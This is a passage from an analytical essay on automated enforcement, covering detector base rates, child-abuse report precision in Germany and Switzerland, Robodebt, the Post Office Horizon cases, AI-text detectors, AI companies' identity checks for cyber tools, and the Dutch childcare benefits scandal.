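The calculation is simpler in odds. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a flagged user is a planner by the check's detection rate divided by its false positive rate. The first check multiplies the odds by 900 and the second by 90, for a combined factor of 81,000. This raises the odds from one to 999,999 to about one to 12. A third check as good as the second would leave 875 planners and 120 innocent users, a precision of 88%, but the three checks together would miss 325 of the 1,200 planners.

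Independence is a demanding assumption because it requires that innocent people flagged by the first detector are no more likely than other innocent people to be flagged by the second. It would probably fail for Daniel, the crime novelist, because a second program trained on similar data would also flag his questions, as would a reviewer who saw only those messages.

Suppose that 10% of the 1.2 million false flags belong to people like Daniel, and that the second check confirms half of these and 1% of the rest. It then wrongly confirms about 70,800 innocent users instead of 12,000, and precision falls from 7.5% to 1.4%. If a company just runs the first classifier again on the same messages, every flag is confirmed and the second check adds nothing. A second check is therefore most useful when it draws on different evidence, such as Daniel's draft chapters, which would help far more than another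 score for his questions.

### What police found in automated reports

Companies' reports of child sexual abuse material are the best real-world test of this arithmetic, because police forces have counted how many of them involved a crime. Many large US platforms scan what their users upload or send and report suspected cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house, which forwards reports about foreign users to police in those users' countries.

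Germany publishes the fullest figures. Its federal criminal police office, the BKA, received 205,728 NCMEC reports in 2024 and judged 106,353 of them (52%) criminally relevant under German law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint press release by the interior ministry, the police and the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse. The share was similar the year before. Bundestag (2025), a parliamentary paper, puts the number of relevant reports in 2023 at 89,336, just under half of the 180,287 the BKA received that year.

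The most recent evidence is similar. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported in June that the BKA was still getting more than 500 reports a day, only slightly more than half of them relevant. An EU exemption that had allowed companies to scan private messages voluntarily had lapsed on 3 April. The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically, but they fell only slightly, and several large companies kept scanning on other legal grounds.

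False alarms made up a much larger share of an older Swiss count. Federal police received 9,000 pictures in one year, and about 10% were criminal, according to Swissinfo's *US apps send thousands of private photos to Swiss police*. The rest were ordinary photographs, such as families at the beach. The Swiss and German percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Swiss counted pictures and the Germans counted reports. The technology may well have improved since the Swiss count.

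A precision of 52% is far better than the 0.09% in the example. It also implies that the systems behind the reports are rarely wrong about any one file. For instance, if companies had checked a billion files to produce the 99,375 German reports that were not relevant, they would have wrongly reported about one file in 10,000. Police still received about 270 irrelevant reports a day, each indicating that somebody may have committed one of the most stigmatised crimes.

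"Not criminally relevant" is a broader category than "false positive". US law and company rules differ from German law, so a detector may have correctly found what it was looking for even when the BKA had no offence to pursue. A criminally relevant report also does not always lead to a dangerous adult. According to the German press release, many young suspects filmed themselves or passed images on thoughtlessly, without realising that this could be a crime.

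Relevance is also only the first test a report must pass. heise online's *Sexual abuse* cites the BKA's president, Holger Münch, as saying that out of the 205,000 reports, his office forwarded cases to the state authorities 16,000 times. That would be about 8% if each case came from one report, but this figure underestimates precision because several reports can concern the same person and a report of a real crime may contain nothing that identifies a suspect.

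It is less clear what happened after that. In September 2026, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues asked the government, in the AfD parliamentary question *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (2026), how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to an investigation, a search, a charge or a conviction. The EU as a whole seems to know little more. According to Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*, the European Commission conceded in its 2025 evaluation of voluntary scanning that the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the practice is proportionate. Breyer campaigns against scanning, but the lack of data is awkward for both sides.

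### Known files and new ones

The German figure is so much better than the hypothetical one partly because much of the detection is hash-matching against a list of known abuse images. The European Commission names Microsoft's PhotoDNA as the most widely used tool of this kind. The difficult judgement, whether a picture shows abuse, has already been made by the time an image goes on the list, so the software only has to recognise a copy. It can still go wrong, as it did with Discord's chessboards, if it matches pictures that merely look similar or if the list contains a mistake.

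A classifier assesses pictures that nobody has reviewed, so it can find new abuse, which matching cannot. New images may point to a child who is being abused now. But a classifier is fully exposed to the base-rate problem, because when abuse images are rare among the pictures it scans, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose a service scans a billion images, of which 10,000 are illegal and half of those are on the list. If matching finds all 5,000 listed images and wrongly flags one innocent image in ten million, it produces about 100 false flags and has a precision of 98%. A classifier with the 90% detection rate and 0.1% false positive rate used above would find 4,500 of the other 5,000, but it would also flag a million innocent images, for a precision of 0.45%. Before reporting anyone, the service would have to make the classifier much stricter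 and miss more illegal images, or have staff review its flags.

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Hash-matching produced 12,614 of these (84%), and a classifier for new material produced 2,018 (13%). Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming or trafficking. The company does not explain the remaining 254.

OpenAI sent many more reports, 126,597 in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That was 69% more than the 75,027 it sent in the first half of 2025. *Trust & transparency* doesn't say how many came from matching and how many from classifying, so it's hard to guess how reliable they were. The number of users reported is also unclear, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or file, and follow-up reports on serious cases.

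Neither company's totals show how many reports the police found usable. But Anthropic's breakdown suggests why the German precision figures may be too high for other kinds of misuse. Most of Anthropic's child-safety reports came from comparing files with a list. No comparable list exists for plans of violence, because people describe their plans in their own words, and a novelist may use much the same words. Classifiers and people have to detect these plans instead.

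### When investigators cannot keep up

The number of NCMEC reports reaching the BKA nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, from 55,635 to 205,728. Staff there are already overwhelmed, according to heise online. A database of fingerprints of known images helps somewhat, because officers don't have to look at every one again.

In a written reply to parliament, Austria's interior minister, Karner (2026), said that reports with a link to Austria rose from 15,882 in 2023 to 21,830 in 2025, while the federal unit that receives them still had the five posts it was given in 2018. That is more than 4,000 reports per post in 2025. The law obliges the police to look into every initial suspicion of such an offence, so they cannot ignore the weaker reports. The ministry uses software to sort the reports before an officer takes over. The minister could not say how many reports led to a completed investigation,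 because nobody keeps that statistic.

Officers from a network of US child-abuse task forces backed by the Justice Department said in February 2026 that Meta's automated tools were flooding them with "junk" reports, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026). Some of the reports described nothing criminal. Briefly's *Meta's AI sending junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say* adds that others suggested a crime may have occurred but lacked the images or messages an officer would need to pursue it. These incomplete reports are not false, but the police cannot use them, and a more accurate detector would not improve them.

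The officers suspected that a 2024 reporting law was leading Meta to report too much. Their evidence is testimony rather than a count, and they cannot see Meta's thresholds. Their suspicion is still plausible, because a company that may be punished for failing to report, but faces no penalty for a pointless report, has reason to lower its threshold and leave the sorting to the police.

Extra reports can make the police catch fewer offenders. Suppose a unit can open 1,000 files a month and receives 1,000 reports, of which 500 are real cases. It reaches all 500. A company then lowers its detector's threshold and sends another 1,000 reports, of which 100 are real. The unit now has 600 real cases, but if it picks files at random, it will reach only about 300. The extra false positives make it miss offenders the detector has flagged. A unit that can tell strong reports from weak ones will do better,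 but sorting also takes time.

The reports are still useful to the police. The Bundestag paper states that German police already rely on them for a considerable part of the cases they solve. Half of 205,728 is more than 100,000 reports of suspected crimes, many of which the police would probably not have learned of otherwise.

### Searching where the offence is less rare

A defender of automated detection can reply that a company need not scan all 1.2 billion people and can look only at users among whom the offence is more common. Suppose it picks out a million users who have shown some warning sign, and this group contains 500 of the 1,200 planners. The base rate is now one in 2,000. The same detector flags 450 planners and about 1,000 innocent users, so precision rises from 0.09% to 31%.

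This is a strong reply, and the second check described above works for much the same reason, since it examines a group in which the first detector has already concentrated the planners. However, the company misses many more planners this way. It never looks at the 700 outside the group, and it misses another 50 inside it. It catches 450 of 1,200, whereas scanning everyone caught 1,080.

The risk to innocent people in the group depends on whether the company keeps the same threshold. If it does, each of them still has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, as when the company scanned everybody, and people outside the group no longer face that risk. But a company that thinks a group is dangerous will be tempted to lower the threshold for it. If it accepts a false positive rate of 1% to catch 95% of the group's planners, it catches 25 more planners and wrongly flags about 9,000 more people. Precision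 falls back to about 4.5%, and innocent members are ten times as likely to be flagged as before. Biologists experienced a mild version of this in June 2026, when they were subject to Anthropic's widest safety margin.

How the company defines the group also matters. It can select users by something they did, such as asking for a particular person's home address. If it instead selects them by age, nationality or religion, the burden falls on people who can do nothing to leave the group. An enforcer's own records can also make such a selection look justified. If two groups of equal size offend equally often, but the enforcer scans nine times as many people in the first, about 90% of the offenders it finds will come from that group.

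Scanning for child abuse images may burden young people in this way even if nobody selects them, because their private pictures are likely to resemble the images the software is meant to detect. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament quoted by Meister, objected that the irrelevant reports intrude especially on the intimate privacy of minors. Swiss police said they promptly deleted the innocent pictures they received, but somebody had already looked at them.

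Even a group with a very high base rate contains innocent cases. The BKA automatically collects links from criminal platforms whose data it has seized and asks hosting companies to remove the content. Most links on such a platform may well lead to abuse material. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes a notice that reached the hosting company Flokinet on a Monday. One of the two links led to a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer, and the other to a song by a Spanish opera singer. Both videos were on YouTube, and the Flokinet service that had once displayed them had been offline for half a year. The company pointed out within two hours that the material was neither illegal nor on its servers. The BKA withdrew the accusation on Thursday, after a journalist asked whether anyone had checked the links.

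## Reversed burden of proof: when the accused must disprove a flag

Flokinet could answer the BKA's accusation within two hours because anyone could open the two links. It is much harder for people to show what they earned five years ago, or what they meant by a question, and some enforcers treat a missing answer as proof of guilt.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It normally rests on the accuser, so if Joan's agency cannot show that she earned an extra $600 in March, she keeps her money. When the burden is reversed, the accused must disprove an allegation that the accuser has not proved. The agency then tells Joan she owes $600, and she owes it until she produces a payslip.

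### Duties, licences and accusations

Enforcers often demand proof without reversing the burden. They may impose a duty to supply information, which only obliges a person to answer a question, or require a licence, which a person must earn before doing something risky. The easiest way to tell these demands apart from a reversed burden is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | Example | If Joan does nothing |
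|---|---|---|
| Duty to supply information | The agency asks for her March payslip | She may face a fine or a delay for not answering, but the $600 remains unproved |
| Licence | Her warehouse requires a test before she drives a forklift | She may not drive it, and nobody concludes that she has done wrong |
| Reversed burden of proof | The agency demands $600 unless she shows that she does not owe it | She owes $600 |

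Michigan's MiDAS belongs in the bottom row because it could issue a finding of fraud when a questionnaire was not returned. HMRC's child benefit letters are harder to place. An agency may reasonably ask parents to show that they still live in the country, but HMRC stopped the payments before asking.

A reversed burden can be fair. A train passenger who cannot show a ticket has to pay a penalty, even though the inspector has not proved that she never bought one. This is fair because she knew she had to keep the ticket, an honest passenger can nearly always produce it, the penalty is small, and the inspector has no practical way to check for himself. Under Robodebt, people had not known they would need to keep their old pay records, honest recipients often could not produce them, the debts could be large, and the government could have obtained the records from employers.

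### The design of Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared claimants' declarations with tax records for years before Robodebt. A discrepancy was a reason to open a file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the claimant and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to provide details. They could raise a debt only after this review.

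According to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reproduced at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), the department began in 2015 to treat income that employers had reported to the tax office as sufficient grounds for a debt, even if neither the employer nor the claimant had confirmed it. A claimant had to supply details that contradicted the figure, or the system would automatically raise a debt and possibly add a 10% penalty.

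The department planned to apply this to 866,857 discrepancies from the three financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, and the government later added five more years. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed 43 years to get through the first batch. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from this one. Those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, which in effect left the investigation to the people the department suspected.

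Robodebt claimants were badly placed to disprove the debts alleged against them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to request or compel production of the payslips and bank statements claimants needed. A claimant could only ask her former employer for payslips.

### The missing legal basis

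Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight, but the scheme spread a longer period's income evenly over its fortnights, the averaging fault described earlier. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) adds that Human Services tested the method that year and that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff reached by hand.

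In February 2015 officials told ministers that the proposal would need new legislation. By the time it reached the Cabinet's spending committee in March, the proposal no longer mentioned averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The committee approved it.

Eleven years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers as they prepared the submission to the spending committee. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The commission cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It decided that it lacked the admissible evidence to refer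 Withnell or Wilson for prosecution.

### How silence became a debt

Once the online system was running, a claimant could acquire a debt without ever hearing from the department:

1. The program found that employers had reported more income to the tax office than the claimant had declared.
2. The department wrote to the postal address or online account it had on file, which could be years out of date. It told the claimant to respond online, and deliberately left out the telephone number of the team responsible.
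3. If no answer came, the program accepted the employer's figure. It did the same if the claimant confirmed the figure, as many did because it was their correct income for the year. Nobody had warned them that the program would then average it.
4. The program divided the figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
5. Wherever the result exceeded what the claimant could earn without losing benefit, the program recorded an overpayment, and the department raised a debt.
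6. The department recovered the money. If a current claimant had not agreed to a repayment plan within 28 days, it automatically withheld part of her benefit. It could send debt collectors after former claimants or take their tax refunds. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, it issued the vast majority of its orders to seize money held by third parties automatically.

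Nobody needed evidence of what the claimant had earned in any particular fortnight at any of these steps.

Claimants who tried to answer had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some claimants were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The online system sometimes broke down or deleted income that people had already declared.

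The department had good warning that most people would not reply. In 2015 it ran a pilot with 1,000 claimants and then 1,600, and about 60% did not respond when it tried to contact them. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department but did not send it to her. In September 2016 the scheme expanded from a trial of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

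### What silence is worth as evidence

A defender of the scheme could treat an ignored letter as evidence that the person owes the debt, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much likelier the guilty are to stay silent than the innocent. In the 125 cases that Joan's agency flagged, 80 people had broken the rules and 45 had not. If 60% of each group fail to answer, the silent group consists of 48 rule-breakers and 27 innocent people. Its precision is 64%, the same as for all 125 cases, so the agency has learned nothing from the silence.

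Like a second check, silence multiplies the odds of guilt by a factor, which is the share of rule-breakers who stay silent divided by the share of innocent people who do. Here the factor is 0.6 / 0.6, or 1, so the odds don't change. Innocent people have more reason to reply, though. If only 45% of them stay silent, compared with 75% of rule-breakers, the factor rises to about 1.7 and the precision of the silent group to 75%, so one in four silent people is still innocent. If most people are silent because they have moved house, the factor will be close to 1.

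Replying does not protect everyone either. In the first version of the example, 18 innocent people answer the letter. If a third of them cannot find a payslip, the agency demands money from 33 of the 45 people it wrongly flagged. An official could have cleared most of them by telephone.

A reversed burden also makes the enforcer's own statistics unreliable. About 80% of the letters that Human Services sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. The department rejected the term, but 20% was probably too low an estimate of the errors. It counted only people who had cleared themselves. Someone who owed nothing but never saw the letter was recorded as a successful recovery. In early 2017 the minister required a manual step before any averaging, and under that version about 48% of the people who received a letter ended up with no debt. Other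 parts of the process changed too, so the manual step may not explain the whole difference.

### The last-resort defence

By January 2017, newspapers were full of reports of wrong debts. Social Services then got new advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if a claimant had been given a chance to supply better information and hadn't. This was the best argument anyone made for Robodebt. Officials often have to decide on incomplete evidence, and a person who ignores a fair request has a weak complaint if the decision goes against her. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, whom officials had misled, reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information.

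The scheme continued for nearly three more years. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports 681,292 reviews under the version that began in early 2017, and notes that most of the people the scheme targeted were targeted after that point.

The argument fails because giving the accused a chance to reply adds nothing to the accuser's evidence. A yearly total shows what someone earned in a given fortnight only if she earned the same amount every fortnight. If the department had no evidence of steady earnings before it wrote to her, her failure to answer did not provide any.

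Two claimants took this point to the Federal Court in 2019. Ms Masterton filed the first case in February. The department then recalculated her debt using other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the proceedings. It could evidently assess a debt without averaging when it had a reason to. Deanna Amato filed the second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. The government settled Amato's case in November, with a court declaration to the same effect, and announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. It closed the scheme on 30 June 2020, having agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

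### What the demand for proof did to people

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme was inaccurate and unlawful. It also found harm well beyond the financial losses. People who had honestly declared their income described feeling vilified and worn down, and some witnesses said a debt demand had led them to consider suicide. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves gave evidence. The Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths, but accepted that nobody could reliably count them.

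Some people undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they could not, practically or psychologically, prove otherwise. Joel Townsend, who directs Monash University's law clinics, told LSJ, an Australian law journal, that many disadvantaged people will be unable to disprove a government allegation, which compounds their disadvantage. The harm from a reversed burden therefore falls unevenly. A claimant with good records, a helpful former employer and spare time could clear a false debt, while someone with the same earnings who was ill or homeless would probably have to pay.

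The scheme was also unfair to people who really had been overpaid, because they could not find out how much they owed or why. Some of their debts may have been smaller than the cost of collecting them.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts apply a narrower version of the same idea. Prosecutors must still prove guilt, but the court presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In *Computer says guilty*, Green (2023) quotes the classic wording of this presumption, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time".

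Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone who relied on computer evidence to prove that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended that courts presume this instead, as Computer Weekly recounts, and Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. The presumption has a sensible purpose, since without it a prosecutor might need an engineer to vouch for every till receipt and telephone bill.

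It failed badly in the Post Office cases. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts, and an accounting system called Horizon calculated what those accounts should contain. From 1999 the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for theft and fraud based on shortfalls that Horizon displayed. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 between 1999 and 2015 (more than 50 a year), compared with 90 in the previous 11 years (about eight a year), most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996.

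In such a case the presumption established most of what the prosecution had to prove. If a court accepted that £10,000 was missing, the only question left was where it had gone, and the subpostmaster was the person who had handled the cash. Her obvious defence was that the money had never been missing, but to raise it she needed evidence of a fault in a system that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled.

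In theory, she had to meet only a low threshold to rebut the presumption, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. Once a defendant meets it, the prosecution must prove to the criminal standard that the system was reliable. But *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable* calls the challenge "frequently" insurmountable, particularly where a large institution runs the system. Hundreds of subpostmasters had lost their cases by December 2019, when a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. He was ruling on a civil case that many subpostmasters had brought together, with resources none of them would have had alone.

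Green stresses that the presumption does not lessen the culpability of the Post Office's managers and lawyers, or of those at Fujitsu. A prosecutor who knows of faults and keeps quiet can mislead a court under any rule of evidence, but the presumption made this easier because the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was reliable unless a defendant could first cast doubt on it.

Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the UK government opened a 12-week call for evidence, announced in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* describes an amendment proposed in the House of Lords that would overturn the presumption and let courts question whoever submits computer evidence about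 its reliability. After the public inquiry into Horizon published its first volume in July 2025, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still described the presumption as current law and called for urgent reform.

The presumption would be even less useful for judging an AI company's flags. Horizon was meant to record transactions, so if it worked properly, its figures were right. A classifier that works properly still flags innocent people like Daniel, so a court that presumed the software had worked would still know very little about the person it had flagged.

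### Students and AI-text detectors

Universities have accused students of misconduct after flags from AI-text detectors, which estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. In October 2025 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Many of the cases began with a flag from a detector made by the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin. The university asked accused students for evidence such as handwritten notes and their internet search histories. It took six months to clear one nursing student, and during that time her academic record showed her results as withheld.

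The university told the ABC that the figures were substantially overstated, and that it had dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. It had also dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Dismissing detector-only cases was a safeguard that Robodebt lacked, because there the calculation alone was enough to raise a debt. Still, a student under investigation had to prepare a defence before anyone had shown that she had cheated. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

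A conventional plagiarism report includes the text a student is accused of copying, so she and her tutor can compare it with her work. An AI-text detector gives a score but no source text to compare. The student then has to prove that she didn't use AI, and her best evidence is a record of her drafts, which she may not have thought to keep. Missing drafts are weak evidence of AI use if many honest students write straight into a single file.

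Placing the whole burden of proof on the university also has a drawback. A student who copies out a chatbot's answer by hand leaves almost no evidence, so a university that demanded conclusive proof would let nearly all such cases go. A tutor can partly solve this problem by asking the student to explain her essay in person. Her answers provide new evidence, which can count for or against her and does not depend on what she happened to save.

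### Identity checks for AI security tools

AI companies have begun asking some users to prove who they are before giving them fuller access to risky abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates why with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from somebody repairing a program or planning to break into one. An identity check adds evidence from outside the conversation.

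OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak Access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April OpenAI was planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. Anthropic has since opened its own scheme more widely, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized.

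| | OpenAI's Daybreak Access | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| What an individual needs | Identity check, paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key | Identity details, paid plan, a description of the security work and a promise to meet security requirements |
| Who is left out | Under-18s, people in unsupported regions and anyone who fails the identity check | Individuals, from the two higher tiers; organisations whose main business falls outside defensive work may also be ineligible |
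| Extra caution | GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards at the lower tier | Applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers |
| If the company refuses | Support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks | Anthropic publishes general grounds for refusal |

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's identity check includes a government ID and the "know your customer" checks used in banking. OpenAI may also ask about an applicant's organisation, its security capabilities and the work it wants to do. One factor is whether the applicant can strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, which favours established firms over beginners. Anthropic reviews every applicant for its highest tier in depth with the US government.

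An honest penetration tester may be unable to get the access she needs, even with her client's written permission. If she works for herself and applies to Anthropic as an individual, she can get only Defense Access, which covers her own code and systems. To use it on a client's systems she needs a further approval, and only an administrator of an organisation already in the programme can apply for that. Her client's letter would satisfy a court that she was authorised, but it does not exempt her from these rules.

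Biologists face a similar arrangement if they want Anthropic's less restricted Mythos model.

### Licence or reversed burden?

There is a strong case for calling these identity checks ordinary licensing. Pharmacists and pilots also have to prove themselves before they are trusted with something dangerous, and few people regard that as an accusation. An applicant can usually produce a passport more easily than a payslip from five years ago. If she fails the check, she keeps her account and the standard model, which Anthropic still lets her use for secure code review and for finding flaws in her own source code. Without identity checks, the companies would have to either block specialists along with attackers or give both the same help.

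Critics can answer that the flag often comes before the application. Anthropic invites security professionals to apply if its classifiers are blocking their work, so a typical applicant has already had honest requests refused. She must now prove her good character to stop the refusals, but no document can prove that a person has no bad intentions. If the company rejects her application without detailed reasons, she cannot tell whether it doubts her honesty or could not read her passport. If every leading company adopts similar rules, people without the right documents may be shut out of part of their profession, although no one has found that they did anything wrong.

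The critics are right about the burden, but these programmes are licences if we judge them by what happens when a person does nothing. A specialist who never applies keeps the same access as every other user, and neither company's rules treat her failure to apply as a finding of misuse. The companies can still run the programmes unfairly, by making a licence needlessly hard to get or by giving no useful reason for a refusal.

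Taking away access that somebody already has is more troubling. OpenAI removed some individual users from Daybreak's lower tier while correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised for what it called its own error and told them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee that they would get their access back. OpenAI has not said whether the fault had let these users in without a proper check. If it had, OpenAI had good reason to check them again, but if they had already passed a proper check, the company made them deal with the consequences of its mistake.

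An identity check comes closest to reversing the burden of proof when a user's whole account depends on it. People may lose their ChatGPT accounts if they do not complete a check that OpenAI requests. If the company records this as a failure to verify, it is enforcing a duty to supply information, though with a heavy penalty. But if a misuse flag prompted the request and the company treats silence as confirmation, it is repeating the inference made under Robodebt.

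Companies could also make that inference less visibly, by letting a classifier treat unverified users as more suspicious. Suppose that 5% of honest people who ask security questions have passed an identity check, and 1% of malicious ones have. Passing the check divides the odds that a user is malicious by five, which is a good reason to trust that user more. Not having passed multiplies the odds by only 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, which is almost no reason for suspicion.

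## Opacity: decisions that people cannot see or understand

If a classifier treated unverified users as more suspicious, those users would probably never find out. They would get more refusals than other users, but few of them would have anyone to compare results with. This is an example of opacity, which means that a person cannot find out whether an enforcer has made a decision about her, what rule it applied, or what evidence it used.

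### Five things that can be hidden

An enforcer can hide any of five things while being open about the others. The table applies the five to the case of Joan, whose agency flagged her because a shop had filed $600 of wages late.

| What the enforcer hides | What Joan would not know | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| That a rule exists | Her agency compares declarations with tax records | Everyone |
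| That it has flagged a person | The program picked out her file | Joan |
| The reason | Her declared income for March looks $600 too low | Joan |
| The evidence | The figure includes wages filed by a shop she left in January | Joan |
| The system's error rate | 36% of the people it flags have broken no rule | The public |

To contest the decision, Joan needs to know that she was flagged, why, and on what evidence. If she knows only that the agency suspects her, all she can do is insist that she is honest. If she also knows that March is in dispute, she can check her payslips from the warehouse, but they will match what she declared. She would think to phone the shop only if she saw the evidence. Knowing the error rate would help her much less, because it can't show whether she is among the 36%.

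Voters and legislators can judge the system without seeing Joan's payslips, but they need to know that it exists, roughly what information it uses and how often it is wrong. Some faults are visible only when looking at the system as a whole. If the agency checked foreign claimants ten times as often as citizens, no single claimant's file would reveal it.

Robodebt hid the reason: claimants knew about the debts but not about the averaging behind them.

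### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority kept parents, judges and members of parliament badly informed for years about how it recovered childcare benefits. Two parliamentary committees investigated. The first questioned ministers and senior officials under oath and published the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). The second examined three decades of fraud policy for the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), whose title means roughly "blind to people and the law". (Tweede Kamer is the Dutch name of the same House.)

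Childcare allowance began in 2005. The tax authority's benefits department paid it in advance, and parents had to contribute too. Until 2011 the department's computers were so poor that it could check claims only afterwards, sometimes five years later. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation and is also the highest court for these cases, had recommended a hardship clause to allow exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because exceptions would disrupt a department that had to run like a machine.

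In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut the allowance to zero if a parent had not paid her contribution. He replied that the department could set a lower amount instead and should judge each case on its merits. He called cutting the allowance to zero only "arguable". The department chose to do so anyway, and later applied the same rule to administrative errors such as a missing signature. Officials and judges came to call this the "all or nothing" approach.

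Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the allowance covers €10,000, and a mother pays only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. A proportionate rule would reduce the allowance by the share of costs left unpaid, so she would owe about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owed the full €10,000, although the childcare centre already had the money. Over the standard 24 instalments, that is about €417 a month. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they also faced the largest repayment demands, some above €100,000.

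### How mistakes became fraud

In the spring of 2013, Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Ministers promised to be tougher. The department received €25 million for extra checks. It had to earn this money back every year by reducing the benefits it had awarded incorrectly, and a parent's honest mistake counted towards that target as much as fraud did.

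A new team, called CAF, looked for people organising large-scale fraud, including through childcare organisations. When the department suspected an organisation, it could stop payments to all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually. Senior officials discussed this as a problem of "80% wrong/20% correct", meaning that a fifth of the parents might be innocent. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' committee, no figures supported that ratio. Nobody had measured the department's error rate, so even its own managers did not know it. In the best-known case, CAF 11, the department pursued several hundred families although investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation.

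Normally, parents who could not pay had the right to a personal repayment plan, under which they paid what they could afford for two years. The department refused a plan if it thought the debt probably arose from "malice or gross negligence". Those parents had to repay everything in 24 instalments, and the department could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. From 2012 to 2019, the department applied the "malice or gross negligence" label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people, often because they had been late in reporting that the childcare had stopped.

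A later random check found the label unjustified in 94% of cases by present-day criteria. A case failed the check if the department had not properly recorded its reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents its grounds, so some of these parents may still have made mistakes or even acted in bad faith. But parents could hardly contest an accusation of bad faith without knowing its basis, and in some cases the department had recorded nothing it could have shown them.

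### The risk model and nationality

After the Bulgarian case, the department also checked more applications before paying, and it used a risk-classification model to help choose which ones. The model was trained on past correct and incorrect applications and scored new ones using several dozen indicators. Staff then examined the applications it selected, could ask for more documents, and made the decisions.

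The Tweede Kamer's committee found that the model could not distinguish a high risk of fraud from a high risk of error. The department still treated the applicants as fraudsters, and refused the allowance to those who could not meet its excessive demands for proof. It had not tested whether its indicators were valid or reliable, and it did not correct the model for bias. This created a feedback loop, in which extra checks on single parents found more of their mistakes and led the model to select even more single parents. Another rule selected applications with both a high allowance and a high risk score, which further disadvantaged people on low incomes. The department checked single mothers, people on low incomes and people of non-Dutch origin disproportionately often.

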